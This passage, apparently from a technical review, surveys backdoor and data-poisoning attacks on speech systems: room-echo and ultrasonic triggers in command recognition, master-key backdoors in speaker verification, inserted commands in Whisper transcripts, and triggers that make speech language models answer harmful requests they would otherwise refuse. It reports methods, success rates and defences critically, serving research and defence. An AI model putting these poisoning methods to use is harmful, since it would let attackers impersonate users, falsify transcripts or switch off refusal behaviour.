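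where $n$ is background noise. For most audio triggers, this echo is a source of distortion. In TrojanRoom, the echo of one particular room is the trigger, and the attacker only has to speak there.

Since everyone who speaks in the room produces the same echo, Chen and colleagues make the backdoor also depend on a specific word outside the model's vocabulary. They add the echo only to recordings of that word and label these as the target command, so the model still interprets ordinary commands spoken in the room correctly. A generative network can approximate the echo from general features of the room, such as its size and surfaces, so the attacker does not need to measure it. Developers often add artificial echoes to their training data, which makes the poisoned clips somewhat harder to notice.

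The room-echo attack succeeded 93% to 95% of the time in five rooms, against three models with ten commands, when 10% of the training clips were poisoned (the default rate). It became less effective when fewer than 6% were poisoned. In the listening test, volunteers identified 22% of the clips with a room echo as poisoned.

### What listeners noticed

Cai and colleagues compared six attacks under the same conditions, poisoning 1% of clips and testing four types of model. The attacks included PIBA, which optimises a short sound together with the model, and DABA, which uses sounds from the environment. Ten people then judged whether poisoned clips sounded natural.

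| Attack | Success, 10 words | Success, 30 words | Clips judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABA (environmental sound) | 99–100% | 99–100% | 0% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 97–99% | 95–98% | 100% |
| PIBA (optimised sound) | 95–97% | 92–98% | 0% |
| VSVC (changed voice) | 92–100% | 93–98% | 100% |
| PBSM (raised pitch and masked signal) | 90–96% | 93–97% | 98% |
| JingleBack (guitar effects) | 87–96% | 81–98% | 0% |

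The success rates are close together, so the main difference is in how the clips sound. But the listening test was small, with five clips per attack, and other tests gave different results. In the test by Chen and colleagues, volunteers identified half of the clips with an ultrasonic tone, although nobody should be able to hear it. They may have heard a faint click at the start of the tone, which Koffas and colleagues noticed at high volume. Yao and colleagues asked ten people to rate speech quality from 0 to 5. PBSM scored 3.72, VSVC 3.94, their own attack 3.98 and clean speech 4.12, so PBSM sounded noticeably worse than clean speech.

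Lan and colleagues made the test more realistic by mixing 30 poisoned clips with 70 unpoisoned ones. Listeners rated 78% of the unpoisoned clips "clean", compared with 68% of those with FlowMur's trigger and just under 20% of those with a whistle. They most often answered "unsure" for the whistle. When the researchers made FlowMur's trigger ten times as powerful, only 32% of answers were "clean".

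### Results over the air

All the success rates in the comparison table come from digital clips. In a room, the attacker also has to get the trigger to the microphone, and the requirements differ a great deal:

| Trigger | What the attack requires | Position in the clip | Success over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone | A loudspeaker nearby | Matters only if the tone is short | Above 80% up to 1 m, but only in silence |
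| FlowMur | A loudspeaker nearby | Anywhere | 83% in a quiet room and 64% in a restaurant, at 1 m |
| PBSM | A recording processed in advance | Whole clip, with a signal at its loudest part | 53% at 0.5 m |
| VSVC | A recording converted in advance | Whole clip | 80% at 0.5 m |
| JingleBack | A recording processed in advance | Whole clip | Not tested |
| TrojanRoom | A person or loudspeaker in the right room | Whole clip | 93–95% at 1.5 m |

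The ultrasonic tone was the least practical trigger. Koffas and colleagues put a backdoored model in a phone app and played the tone from a laptop. The attack worked reliably only when the phone was right next to the laptop, though home-cinema speakers extended the range to a metre. The tone was too weak to change the result when someone was speaking, so an attacker could insert a command into silence but not replace what a user said.

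Lan and colleagues tested the effects of noise and distance on FlowMur most thoroughly. The attack's success rate fell with distance, especially in the restaurant. Clean performance also fell, from 95% in the quiet room to 73% in the restaurant, so the noise interfered with the words as well as the trigger. The success rate on Speech Commands varied by less than three percentage points across different combinations of phone and laptop. Adding background noise during optimisation and poisoning raised the success rate by about eight percentage points in one of the tests at 1 metre.

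They also played the trigger while six people spoke commands, and it succeeded at least 79% of the time for each person. The trigger was about as loud as their voices in this test. The listeners who seldom noticed it had judged training clips, where the trigger had only a thousandth of the speech's energy. Their answers suggest that someone reviewing the dataset could miss the trigger, but not that a person in the room would.

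Cai and colleagues attribute PBSM's low rate to the phone they used as a microphone, which may not have captured the high-pitched signal well. VSVC has no such signal, and its changes are spread over the frequencies of ordinary speech, which phones are designed to record.

TrojanRoom works less well close to the microphone, because the echo is weakest there compared with the direct sound. Chen and colleagues tested 41 positions in one room, some more than 5 metres away. The success rate was 63% at one position close to the microphone and above 80% at all the others. Rearranging the furniture lowered success considerably, and in a different room of similar size and materials it was only 37% to 69%. Those tests used played or simulated speech. When five volunteers spoke the command themselves, average success ranged from 43% to 95%, depending on the volunteer and the model.

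### Naturalness against reliability

A trigger can be natural in two senses. The poisoned clip can sound like ordinary speech, as it does with VSVC, and this helps it pass a review. The trigger can also occur in everyday life, like the rain and whistles of Xin and colleagues, so the attacker doesn't have to produce it. However, a reviewer might become suspicious after listening to clips with the same whistle for half a minute.

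The second kind of naturalness also makes the backdoor less reliable. A model learns the backdoor best if the trigger never appears with a correct label, but developers who record in ordinary places, or add rain to their data to make a model robust, will supply such examples. Random rotations disabled the rotation trigger for point clouds in this way. Xin and colleagues tested a sound from a real environment by recording voices with cicadas in the background, and report that the success rate remained high. But they did not test how often rain or birdsong that differs from the training sound activates the backdoor, or what happens when the clean training data contains similar sounds.

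## How can one recording pass as any enrolled speaker?

A speech command model chooses from words it learned in training, but speaker verification has no fixed list of speakers, because people usually enrol after the developer has trained the network. Many attacks on voice systems, including *GDBack* (November 2026), avoid this difficulty by targeting speaker identification, which picks one person from a fixed set. To get past a bank's voice check, an attacker needs a recording that works for people who were not in the training data.

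### From a voice to a decision

Speaker verification uses a network called a speaker encoder to turn a recording into a vector, the speaker embedding. Training aims to place embeddings of one person's recordings close together and those of different people far apart (Lepage and Dehak, 2026, *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*). Developers often train the network to identify the speakers in a large collection. They then remove its last layer and use the output of the layer before it as the embedding (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022, *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*).

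A new user enrols by recording a few sentences $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the system stores the average of their embeddings, $v$. When someone later claims to be that user and speaks a sentence $x$, the system accepts the claim if

$$\cos\big(f_\theta(x),\,v\big) > T, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder and $T$ is a threshold. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

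A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts an impostor, and a false rejection when it rejects a genuine user. Raising the threshold $T$ makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. The equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where both are equally frequent, was 11.3% for one encoder that Marras and colleagues tested on short clips. At a stricter threshold with 1% false acceptances, the encoder rejected 23.2% of genuine users.

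Encoders have improved a great deal. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, report that the EER on a standard test fell from 8.8% with an older statistical method to 0.8% with ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, reached 0.12%. But most of the encoders in the attacks below had EERs of 3% to 12% before any poisoning, so they already mistook one speaker for another fairly often.

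### Twenty triggers for twenty kinds of voice

Adding the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker would be the simplest attack, but an encoder that separates speakers well learns to ignore a sound they all share, because it doesn't help tell them apart. If the encoder does learn the trigger, everyone's embeddings move closer together and verification stops working.

In *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (2020), Zhai, Li and colleagues observed both outcomes and proposed an alternative. They grouped the training speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices and gave each cluster its own trigger, a faint tone at a particular frequency. The encoder can learn to associate each tone with a region of the embedding space, and a new user whose voice falls in that region is likely to match the tone. The attacker doesn't know which region the user's voice falls in, so they have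 to play all 20 tones in turn.

They poisoned 15% of the training recordings and tested two encoders, called d-vector and x-vector. One dataset was TIMIT, with 630 people reading sentences, and the other was a sample of 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least one trigger for a speaker absent from training. Each cell gives the EER, then the attack success rate:

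| Encoder and dataset | No poisoning | Same trigger for everyone | One trigger per cluster, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% / 2.5% | 7.7% / 0.0% | 5.3% / 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 0.0% | 4.0% / 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% / 4.0% | 21.1% / 99.5% | 13.0% / 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% / 0.8% | 19.7% / 2.5% | 15.7% / 45.0% |

The single trigger succeeded only once, on an encoder whose equal error rate had almost doubled. The unpoisoned encoders rarely accepted the tones, so the cluster attack's success comes from the backdoor.

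### What a limit on attempts would do

Zhai and colleagues published only the total after 20 attempts. To estimate the success rate after fewer, suppose that each of the 63.5% of vulnerable speakers matches exactly one tone and that the attacker plays the tones in random order. After $k$ attempts the success rate is

$$P(k) = 0.635 \cdot \frac{k}{20}$$

or about 3% after one attempt, 16% after five and 32% after ten. If some speakers match several tones, the early attempts succeed more often. For example, if every attempt had the same independent chance $p$, then $1-(1-p)^{20} = 0.635$ gives $p \approx 4.9\%$, and the success rate would be 22% after five attempts and 40% after ten.

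A system that locked the account after five failures would therefore cut this attack's success from 63.5% to perhaps 16–22%. A delay would help much less. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set rules for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the basic case, NIST allows five consecutive failed biometric attempts, then requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further one, up to a total of 50. An attacker with 20 tones would need about seven and a half minutes of waiting to try them all. (The example is hypothetical for voices, because the same guidelines forbid voice comparison altogether, a ban that NIST's *Change Log* lists among the changes since the first release.)

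Limiting attempts per account also does not stop an attacker who tries one tone on many accounts. If 3% of attempts succeed, the tone would open about 30 of every 1,000 accounts.

Ordinary impostors also benefit from repeated attempts. The poisoned d-vector encoder has an EER of 5.3% on TIMIT. At that false acceptance rate, at least one of 20 unrelated voices would be accepted with probability $1 - 0.947^{20}$, or 66%, which is slightly more than the attack achieved. This calculation assumes independent attempts, which overstates the probability because some people's voices are much easier to match than others'. Still, playing recordings of 20 strangers might have worked about as well as the backdoor, and Zhai and colleagues did not make this comparison.

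### Training the system to accept one voice

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) avoided the need for repeated attempts in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*. They attacked a Siamese network, which processes two pictures with identical copies of one network and decides whether they show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one picture with the attacker's face and labelled the pair "same person", whoever was in the other picture. The attacker doesn't need to know who will enrol, because the label applies to a pair, not a named individual.

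*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to speech, with the attacker's own voice as the trigger. The attacker controls training and poisons between 1% and 25% of the batches, the small groups of recordings that the network processes together. An extra loss term pulls the attacker's embedding towards the average embedding of each speaker in those batches.

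The attack succeeded for 92.0% of enrolled speakers on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb. It counted as a success if the system accepted at least one of the attacker's ten recordings. In another version, all ten were copies of a single recording, so the attacker effectively had one attempt. The attack still succeeded for 87.8% of speakers on TIMIT and 83.1% on VoxCeleb, so it hardly depends on repeated attempts. The equal error rate (EER) rose from 4.3% to 4.5% on TIMIT and from 12.0% to 14.4% on VoxCeleb.

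The attack depends on control of the training algorithm. When Zhao and colleagues kept the normal loss and only replaced some of the other speakers' recordings with the attacker's, the success rate was between 10% and 36%. They give no result for the attacker's voice on an unpoisoned encoder, and their baseline figures are identical to those of Zhai and colleagues, who tested tones. A human voice would probably pass an unpoisoned encoder more often than a tone would, especially on VoxCeleb, where that encoder had an equal error rate of 12%.

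### MasterKey and the average voice

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, a different group from the one behind 6DAttack, wanted a single trigger that works through data poisoning alone. In a preliminary test with a tone, they found that its embedding landed beside one speaker and far from the rest. They therefore looked for a trigger that starts out close to everyone. Using a surrogate encoder, they compute the average embedding $c_j$ of each speaker $j$ in a public dataset and solve

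$$e_p = \arg\min_e \; \mathbb{E}_j\,\lVert e - c_j \rVert_2$$

The solution $e_p$ represents a voice in the middle of all the others. The attacker uses a speech generator to produce a sentence of about three seconds in this voice, then adds it to every training speaker's recordings under that speaker's label. Because the trigger is central, the encoder has to move each speaker's embeddings less to fit the false labels.

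Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six existing encoders on poisoned data from TIMIT and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The trigger made up 15% of each speaker's audio. They then enrolled 310 speakers whose recordings they had kept out of training and attacked each one once. An attack succeeded if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.75.

| Encoder | Success without poisoning | Success after poisoning | EER, before / after |
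|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.8% / 5.7% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.4% / 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 6.4% / 8.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.8% / 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3% / 7.5% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.6% / 9.6% |

VGG-M and ECAPA accepted the trigger for more than half of the speakers before any poisoning, so the backdoor added only about 35 and 15 percentage points respectively. Guo and colleagues emphasise that a 1% poisoning rate still gave success above 40% on three of four encoders. This is weaker evidence for VGG-M, which had accepted the trigger for 52% of speakers without poisoning, and more convincing for ResNet-50 and AERT, which had accepted it for at most 5%. The attack on D-Vector needed at least 9% poisoning, and its success rate fell to zero when the attacker poisoned fewer than three-quarters of the speakers.

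A recording can match many people without any backdoor. Marras and colleagues optimised "master voices" that each matched, on average, 69% of women and 38% of men in one attempt, with the threshold set for 1% false acceptances. They needed access to the encoder's internals, and the resulting recordings rarely worked on other encoders. Versions made with voice-cloning software transferred somewhat better.

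The fixed threshold of 0.75 is a bigger problem for MasterKey. Let $v_1,\dots,v_N$ be the enrolled embeddings and $e$ the trigger's embedding, all scaled to length 1, and let $s$ be the trigger's average similarity to the enrolled speakers. With $\bar v$ as the mean of the enrolled embeddings,

$$s = e\cdot\bar v \;\le\; \lVert\bar v\rVert, \qquad \lVert\bar v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} v_i\cdot v_j$$

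The sum on the right, divided by $N^2$, is the average similarity between enrolled speakers, so this average must be at least $s^2$. If a trigger has a similarity of exactly 0.75 to every speaker, the speakers' average similarity to one another needs to be only 0.56. One recording can therefore match every enrolled speaker in a system that still tells them apart.

But in one of the MasterKey experiments, poisoned data from 500 TIMIT speakers made the trigger match all 921 LibriSpeech speakers with an average similarity of 0.92. The speakers' average similarity to one another must have been about 0.85 or higher, and more than a third of all pairs must have exceeded 0.75. At the 0.75 threshold, the system would also have accepted many ordinary impostors. The poisoned D-Vector's low EER is consistent with this, because EER is measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection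 rates are equal, and that threshold may be much higher than 0.75. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the trigger passes at the EER threshold.

Their comparison with earlier attacks is also unreliable. They say they reproduced the cluster attack on LibriSpeech, but the figures (13.0% EER and 52.0% success) are exactly those that Zhai and colleagues published for VoxCeleb.

### Over the air and by telephone

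The success rates in the MasterKey table are for digital audio fed straight into the encoder (the paper's "line" scenario). Guo and colleagues also tested the attack over the air, playing the trigger through a loudspeaker and recording it with a phone 0.2 to 1 metre away. The success rate on four poisoned encoders was mostly above 80% and did not fall noticeably with distance.

In the telephone test, the researchers played the trigger into one phone and ran the encoder on the audio received at the other end of the call. Calls add noise and remove high and low frequencies, so they had simulated these changes in the poisoned training clips. They report a consistent 80% success rate in one passage and an average above 60% in another. Success dropped considerably when they left out the simulation. They did not test any commercial voice-authentication service.

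The wording of the trigger mattered little. D-Vector encoders poisoned with five different sentences all accepted their trigger for at least 98% of speakers, and an encoder poisoned with one sentence also responded to other sentences in the same voice. The backdoor seems to depend on the voice, so asking a bank's callers to repeat a new phrase each time might not stop it.

### Aiming at particular people

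*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used a separate trigger for each target instead of a universal recording. The triggers were 0.22-second clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards, placed at random positions in the recording. Fortier and colleagues relabelled the poisoned clips as the target speaker and trained ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 speakers.

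In speaker identification, an attack using one click and one target succeeded 97.5% of the time with 0.85% of the training segments poisoned. An attack using 50 clicks and 50 targets poisoned 16.6% of the segments. Its success rate ranged from 45.67% to 95.04% depending on the click and its loudness, with averages of 60% to 69%. Accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 92.2% to about 91.1%. The model almost never confused one click with another, but average success was 5% when 20 targets shared a single click.

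For verification, the person the attacker wants to impersonate is not in the training data, so Fortier and colleagues used a similar-sounding training speaker as a proxy. They first took the 20 targets from an identification attack and chose the most similar enrolled person for each. The cosine similarities were 0.33 to 0.73, and the attack usually succeeded on fewer than 20% of attempts. They then selected the 20 closest pairs in the two datasets, with similarities of 0.75 to 0.98. Several attacks on pairs above 0.80 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but others failed. At 0.98, the two "speakers" might be the same person under different names, a possibility the paper does not discuss.

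Most enrolled speakers had no such close match among the almost 6,000 training speakers. Their nearest match usually had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70. This is also a problem for the cluster attack, which relies on a new user resembling some group of training speakers. Fortier and colleagues report that the cluster attack did not work on VoxCeleb2, and they consider the 25 attempts it can require unrealistic.

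## What can a backdoor do to transcripts and speech language models?

A backdoor in speaker verification produces a wrong yes-or-no decision, while one in a transcription model produces false text that other software may act on.

### From speech to text, and from text to action

Whisper, which OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), is a typical transcription model. It converts a recording into a spectrogram, and a network called the encoder turns this into a sequence of vectors $h$. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probabilities for the next token as

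$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, h,\, c)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text written so far and $c$ holds instructions, such as whether to transcribe or translate. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech from the internet with transcripts of uneven quality. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits the size and variety of this collection for the model's tolerance of noise and accents. Users often fine-tune the model on a small dataset with their own vocabulary, which gives an attacker a much smaller dataset to poison.

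Because a decoder uses the earlier text to predict each word, a backdoored decoder can easily continue the attacker's phrase once it has written the first word. A long phrase therefore may not be much harder to plant than a short one.

A cascaded system passes the transcript to a language model, which answers the user or operates other software. The language model never receives the audio, so it cannot distinguish the user's words from words that a compromised transcription model inserted.

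A speech language model takes the audio directly. Its encoder $E$ turns the recording $x$ into vectors, and a small network called the connector, $g$, converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with a written prompt:

$$y = \mathrm{LM}\big(\big[\,g(E(x)),\ \text{prompt}\,\big]\big)$$

These vectors can carry information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's mood or identity. A backdoor can use that information, and there may be no transcript to check.

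### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the model inserts many words.

Word error rate counts every word equally, whatever it does to the meaning. If "do not open the valve" becomes "do open the valve", the word error rate is 20%. In a sentence of 20 words, the same deletion gives 5%, which is within the normal error of many models. Word error rate is also a poor substitute for an attack success rate, because a high value on triggered recordings shows that the attack ruined the transcript, but not that the model wrote what the attacker wanted.

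### Sounds that add a command

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta poisoned the data used to fine-tune Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model. In their scenario, a laboratory downloads a dataset of spoken commands for a robotic vehicle. Seven people recorded 100 commands each, and copies with background noise brought the training set to 1,700 clips.

Bartolini and colleagues joined a trigger sound to the beginning or end of a recording and added a phrase to its transcript, such as "reboot" or "move forward and stop". The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps. The rest of the transcript stayed correct, so the attack adds a command to what the user said. They mention replacing the whole transcript only as future work.

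With 5% of the clips poisoned, the model output the attacker's phrase for about 90% of test recordings that combined speech with a trigger. The length of the phrase made no consistent difference. The word error rate on clean recordings was about 1% and changed by less than half a percentage point. That low rate is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary speech, because the test clips came from the same 700 recordings of 100 commands as the training clips. Unless the researchers split the data by command, the training clips included nearly every test sentence in another voice.

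The hydraulic lift sound worked much less well when nobody was speaking, with a success rate of barely 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect the cause was their training data, which included clips of industrial noise with empty transcripts. These clips taught the model to write nothing when it received similar sounds.

They then tested a defence that used a voice-activity detector, Silero VAD, to estimate whether each short piece of a recording contained speech. The defence deleted the pieces that scored below a threshold and passed the rest to Whisper. It almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift as triggers, but a car horn after speech still succeeded about 60% of the time, down from 90%. Silero VAD also takes earlier pieces into account, so a horn directly after a sentence may still score as speech.

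The filter also deletes some real speech. The strictest settings raised the word error rate from 1% to as much as 9.5%, and the compromise that Bartolini and colleagues recommend raised it to 4%. All of these tests used digital files.

### Triggers in the way a person speaks

Voice-activity detection cannot remove a trigger that is part of the speech. Lin, Yu and colleagues tested such triggers on three speech language models in *Hidden in the Noise* (2025). Their backdoor is meant to make a model comply with harmful spoken requests that contain the trigger while still refusing those that don't. The attack success rate is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answers.

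Lin and colleagues wrote 2,000 requests in nine risk categories and poisoned 5% of the training portion, which is at most 100 clips. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models without a defence, with Silero VAD, and with Fine-Mixing, which combines the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model.

| Trigger | No defence | Voice-activity detection | Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
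| Changed speaking speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotional tone | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Voice-activity detection stopped the noise trigger but did little against the speed and emotion triggers. Fine-Mixing lowered attack success, but partly by damaging one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Omni. After the mixing, that model began to give irrelevant answers and properly refused at most 22% of harmful requests that had no trigger.

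The volume trigger failed at every poisoning rate, which Lin and colleagues attribute to audio encoders that respond little to loudness. The accent trigger may have changed the models' behavior very little. On AdvBench, an outside collection of harmful requests, the models with the accent backdoor complied with 53% of requests with the trigger, but properly refused only 55% of those without it. On the same collection, the models with speed, emotion or noise backdoors complied with at least 98% of requests with the trigger and refused at least 98% of those without it.

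### Which part of the model holds the backdoor?

A developer who builds a speech language model usually downloads the encoder and the language model from different places. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues asked which of these parts can carry a backdoor. Their system joined WavLM, a widely used speech encoder, to a small language model. Training left the language model's own weights fixed and changed only its adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

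The trigger was a typewriter click as loud as the speech, similar to the clicks that the group used against speaker recognition. They attacked several tasks separately. In emotion recognition, the goal was to make the model answer "angry", and one click was enough. In transcription, the goal was to make the model write one fixed sentence. One click had no effect there, and the attack worked only when clicks continued through the whole recording, about one per second, probably because the model has to suppress every word the person says.

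The researchers then trained each part on poisoned or clean data, or left it fixed. They counted a transcription attack as successful only if the output matched the target sentence exactly.

| What the attacker poisoned | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Connector and adapters, with a clean encoder | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Encoder and adapters, with a clean connector | 98.7% | 95.9% |
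| Encoder and connector, with clean adapters | 97.2% | 100% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 100% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 95.9% |
| Adapters only | 0% | 49.6% |
| Encoder from a poisoned system, other parts then trained on clean data | 0% | 99.9% |
| Connector from a poisoned system, other parts then trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| Adapters from a poisoned system, other parts then trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

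The encoder matters most, and it can learn either backdoor by itself while the other parts stay clean. The most realistic case is a reused encoder, since developers routinely build on encoders that other people trained. In that case the results for the two tasks differ completely, probably because the poisoned encoder makes a recording with a click resemble angry speech, which any clean system trained on top of it will recognise. A fixed sentence has no such natural counterpart, so only the connector and adapters that had learned to link the encoder's output to that sentence could produce it.

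The 0% for transcription means only that no transcript matched the target sentence. The transcripts could still have been wrong, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to ruin them, but Fortier and colleagues give no word error rate for recordings with clicks.

Yun, Ronen and Sharif took that approach in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026). Their attacker downloads an encoder, adds a backdoor and publishes the altered copy without knowing what others will use it for. The training loss is

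$$L = \kappa\, D(\hat o, v) + L_{\text{benign}}$$

where $\hat o$ is the encoder's internal output for a recording with the trigger, $v$ is a fixed vector, $D$ is the distance between them and $\kappa$ is a weight. The second term keeps the output useful for ordinary recordings. With the trigger present, the encoder produces nearly the same vector whatever the person says, so later parts have little information to work with.

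Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the altered encoders for nine tasks. A siren, used as the trigger, raised the word error rate of a transcription system from 11.4% to 98.4%. In a system with an unaltered encoder, the siren raised it only to 14.4%, so nearly all of the damage came from the backdoor. The trigger also reduced accuracy in speaker identification from 76.9% to 0.7%. Even without the trigger, accuracy on that task was lower than the 81.9% reached with the unaltered encoder.

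The researchers also played 204 recordings through loudspeakers 1 metre from a microphone. The siren gave word error rates of 81% to 83% with the backdoor and about 25% without it. In another test, the trigger was a beep followed by a dog's bark. The error rate was 81.9% with the sounds in that order and 12.5% in the reverse order, so the encoder had learned the sequence.

### Fine-tuning the reused encoder

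Fortier and colleagues tried to remove the emotion backdoor by retraining the reused encoder on a clean version of the original dataset. When they retrained the upper 15 of its 24 layers, the attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Retraining all 24 layers reduced this to 19.1%, not far above the 13.8% of clips that a system without a backdoor wrongly labels "angry".

The poisoned training had changed only the upper 15 layers. The backdoor survived clean training that updated only those layers, but largely disappeared when the lower nine could change as well. Changes in the lower layers may have altered the features that the upper layers used to detect the click, but Fortier and colleagues did not test this. Training on a different emotion dataset removed the backdoor with either method, but accuracy on the original dataset fell to 21–23%.

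Removing the backdoor from Yun and colleagues' encoders took much more retraining. Fine-tuning with ten hours of transcribed speech left it in place. The word error rate with the siren fell below 20% only after training with at least 80 hours of transcribed speech and nearly 13 times as much computation. Few tasks other than transcription have that much labelled data.

### A person's own voice as the trigger

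The backdoor in *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) responds to one person's natural voice, so it can activate whenever that person speaks. All of the attacks above require someone to play a sound or alter the speech while the system is in use, and even the voice-conversion triggers described earlier require the attacker to convert a recording first. With this backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to be nearby or know when the recording takes place, and a defence that looks for added sounds won't find any.

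The attacker must control the fine-tuning, and the victim must then use the altered model. Krčo and colleagues assume that the attacker is a dishonest model provider or an insider, or has compromised a stage of training. Someone who could only add a few recordings to a dataset could not carry out the full method, because it adds a training objective.

Transcription models learn to write the same words whoever speaks them. Whisper still retains information about the speaker's identity, although it makes little use of it. A linear classifier could distinguish the main target from other people with about 98% accuracy using the output of Whisper's last encoder layer.

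The first phase of training makes the speaker's identity more prominent. Krčo and colleagues attach a temporary classifier to the encoder and train the model to transcribe audiobooks and name their readers at the same time:

$$L = L_{\text{transcription}} + \lambda L_{\text{speaker}}$$

They then discard the classifier. In the second phase, they fine-tune the model on the target's speech with altered transcripts, mixed with other people's speech and its normal transcripts. The target's speech consisted of two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. Adding the cloned speech raised the success rate from 72.6% to 90.2%. All tests used real recordings from other sessions.

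### One fixed sentence for one speaker

In the simplest version, the model writes the same short sentence whatever the target says. Krčo and colleagues tested this on two transcription models, Whisper-medium and Parakeet, and on two sizes of the speech language model Qwen2.5-Omni. The attack succeeds when the model writes the attacker's sentence for a clip of the target. A false positive is the same output for someone else's clip. The word error rates come from FLEURS and VoxPopuli, two collections the researchers had not used in training.

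| Model | Success, main target | Success, four other targets | False positives, main target's model | WER on FLEURS, before / after | WER on VoxPopuli, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 49.9–67.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% / 13.2% | 12.5% / 16.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 38–81% | 0.0% | 9.2% / 10.3% | 13.1% / 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 8–51% | 3.8% | 5.9% / 30.9% | 13.8% / 14.6% |
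| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 4–43% | 3.8% | 9.9% / 26.3% | 12.9% / 10.4% |

The paper's headline figures are for the main target, whose voice was unusually easy to attack. For the other four people, the attack's success rate was between half and two-thirds on Whisper-medium and never reached 50% on the larger Qwen model. The attack succeeded more often on larger Whisper models, averaging 26% for these four people on the small version and 87% on the large one.

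The Qwen models also produced the sentence for the wrong people. On FLEURS, the 3B model wrote it for 26% of clips and the 7B model for 19%, which accounts for most of the increase in their word error rates. Whisper-medium never did so on FLEURS, yet its word error rate doubled. Further training on a narrow set of recordings might have caused that increase even without a backdoor. Testing a model fine-tuned on the same data with correct transcripts would show how much such training alone raises the error rate, but Krčo and colleagues don't report one.

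People who sound like the target can activate the backdoor by accident. For one target, Whisper-medium output the attacker's sentence for 10.9% of clips from the 16 people with the most similar voices, and those errors came from ten of the 16. But similarity alone doesn't predict who is affected. In a test of the large Whisper model on people with the main target's accent, all 22 false positives came from two speakers.

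### Noise, echo and the telephone

Krčo and colleagues simulated three kinds of poor sound on the main target's clips. Background noise lowered the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and room echo lowered it to 83.5%. Restricting the sound to the frequencies of a telephone call (300 to 3,400 hertz) lowered it to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49.0 points over three training runs.

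The results behind that average vary widely. Given the mean and standard deviation, one of the three percentages must be close to zero, one near 60% and one above 96%. The simulated telephone nearly eliminated the backdoor in one run and barely weakened it in another. An attacker could train several models and publish the one that works best, so the average may understate the risk. Krčo and colleagues suggest that the backdoor relies partly on features of the voice outside the telephone band, and the models may have learned different features in each run.

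### Changing the meaning, and adding instructions

A target will soon notice if every sentence they say is transcribed as the same phrase. The second version of the attack adds or removes a negation, for example by changing "didn't" to "did", and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged. The model can't memorise a single output, because the right change depends on what the person says.

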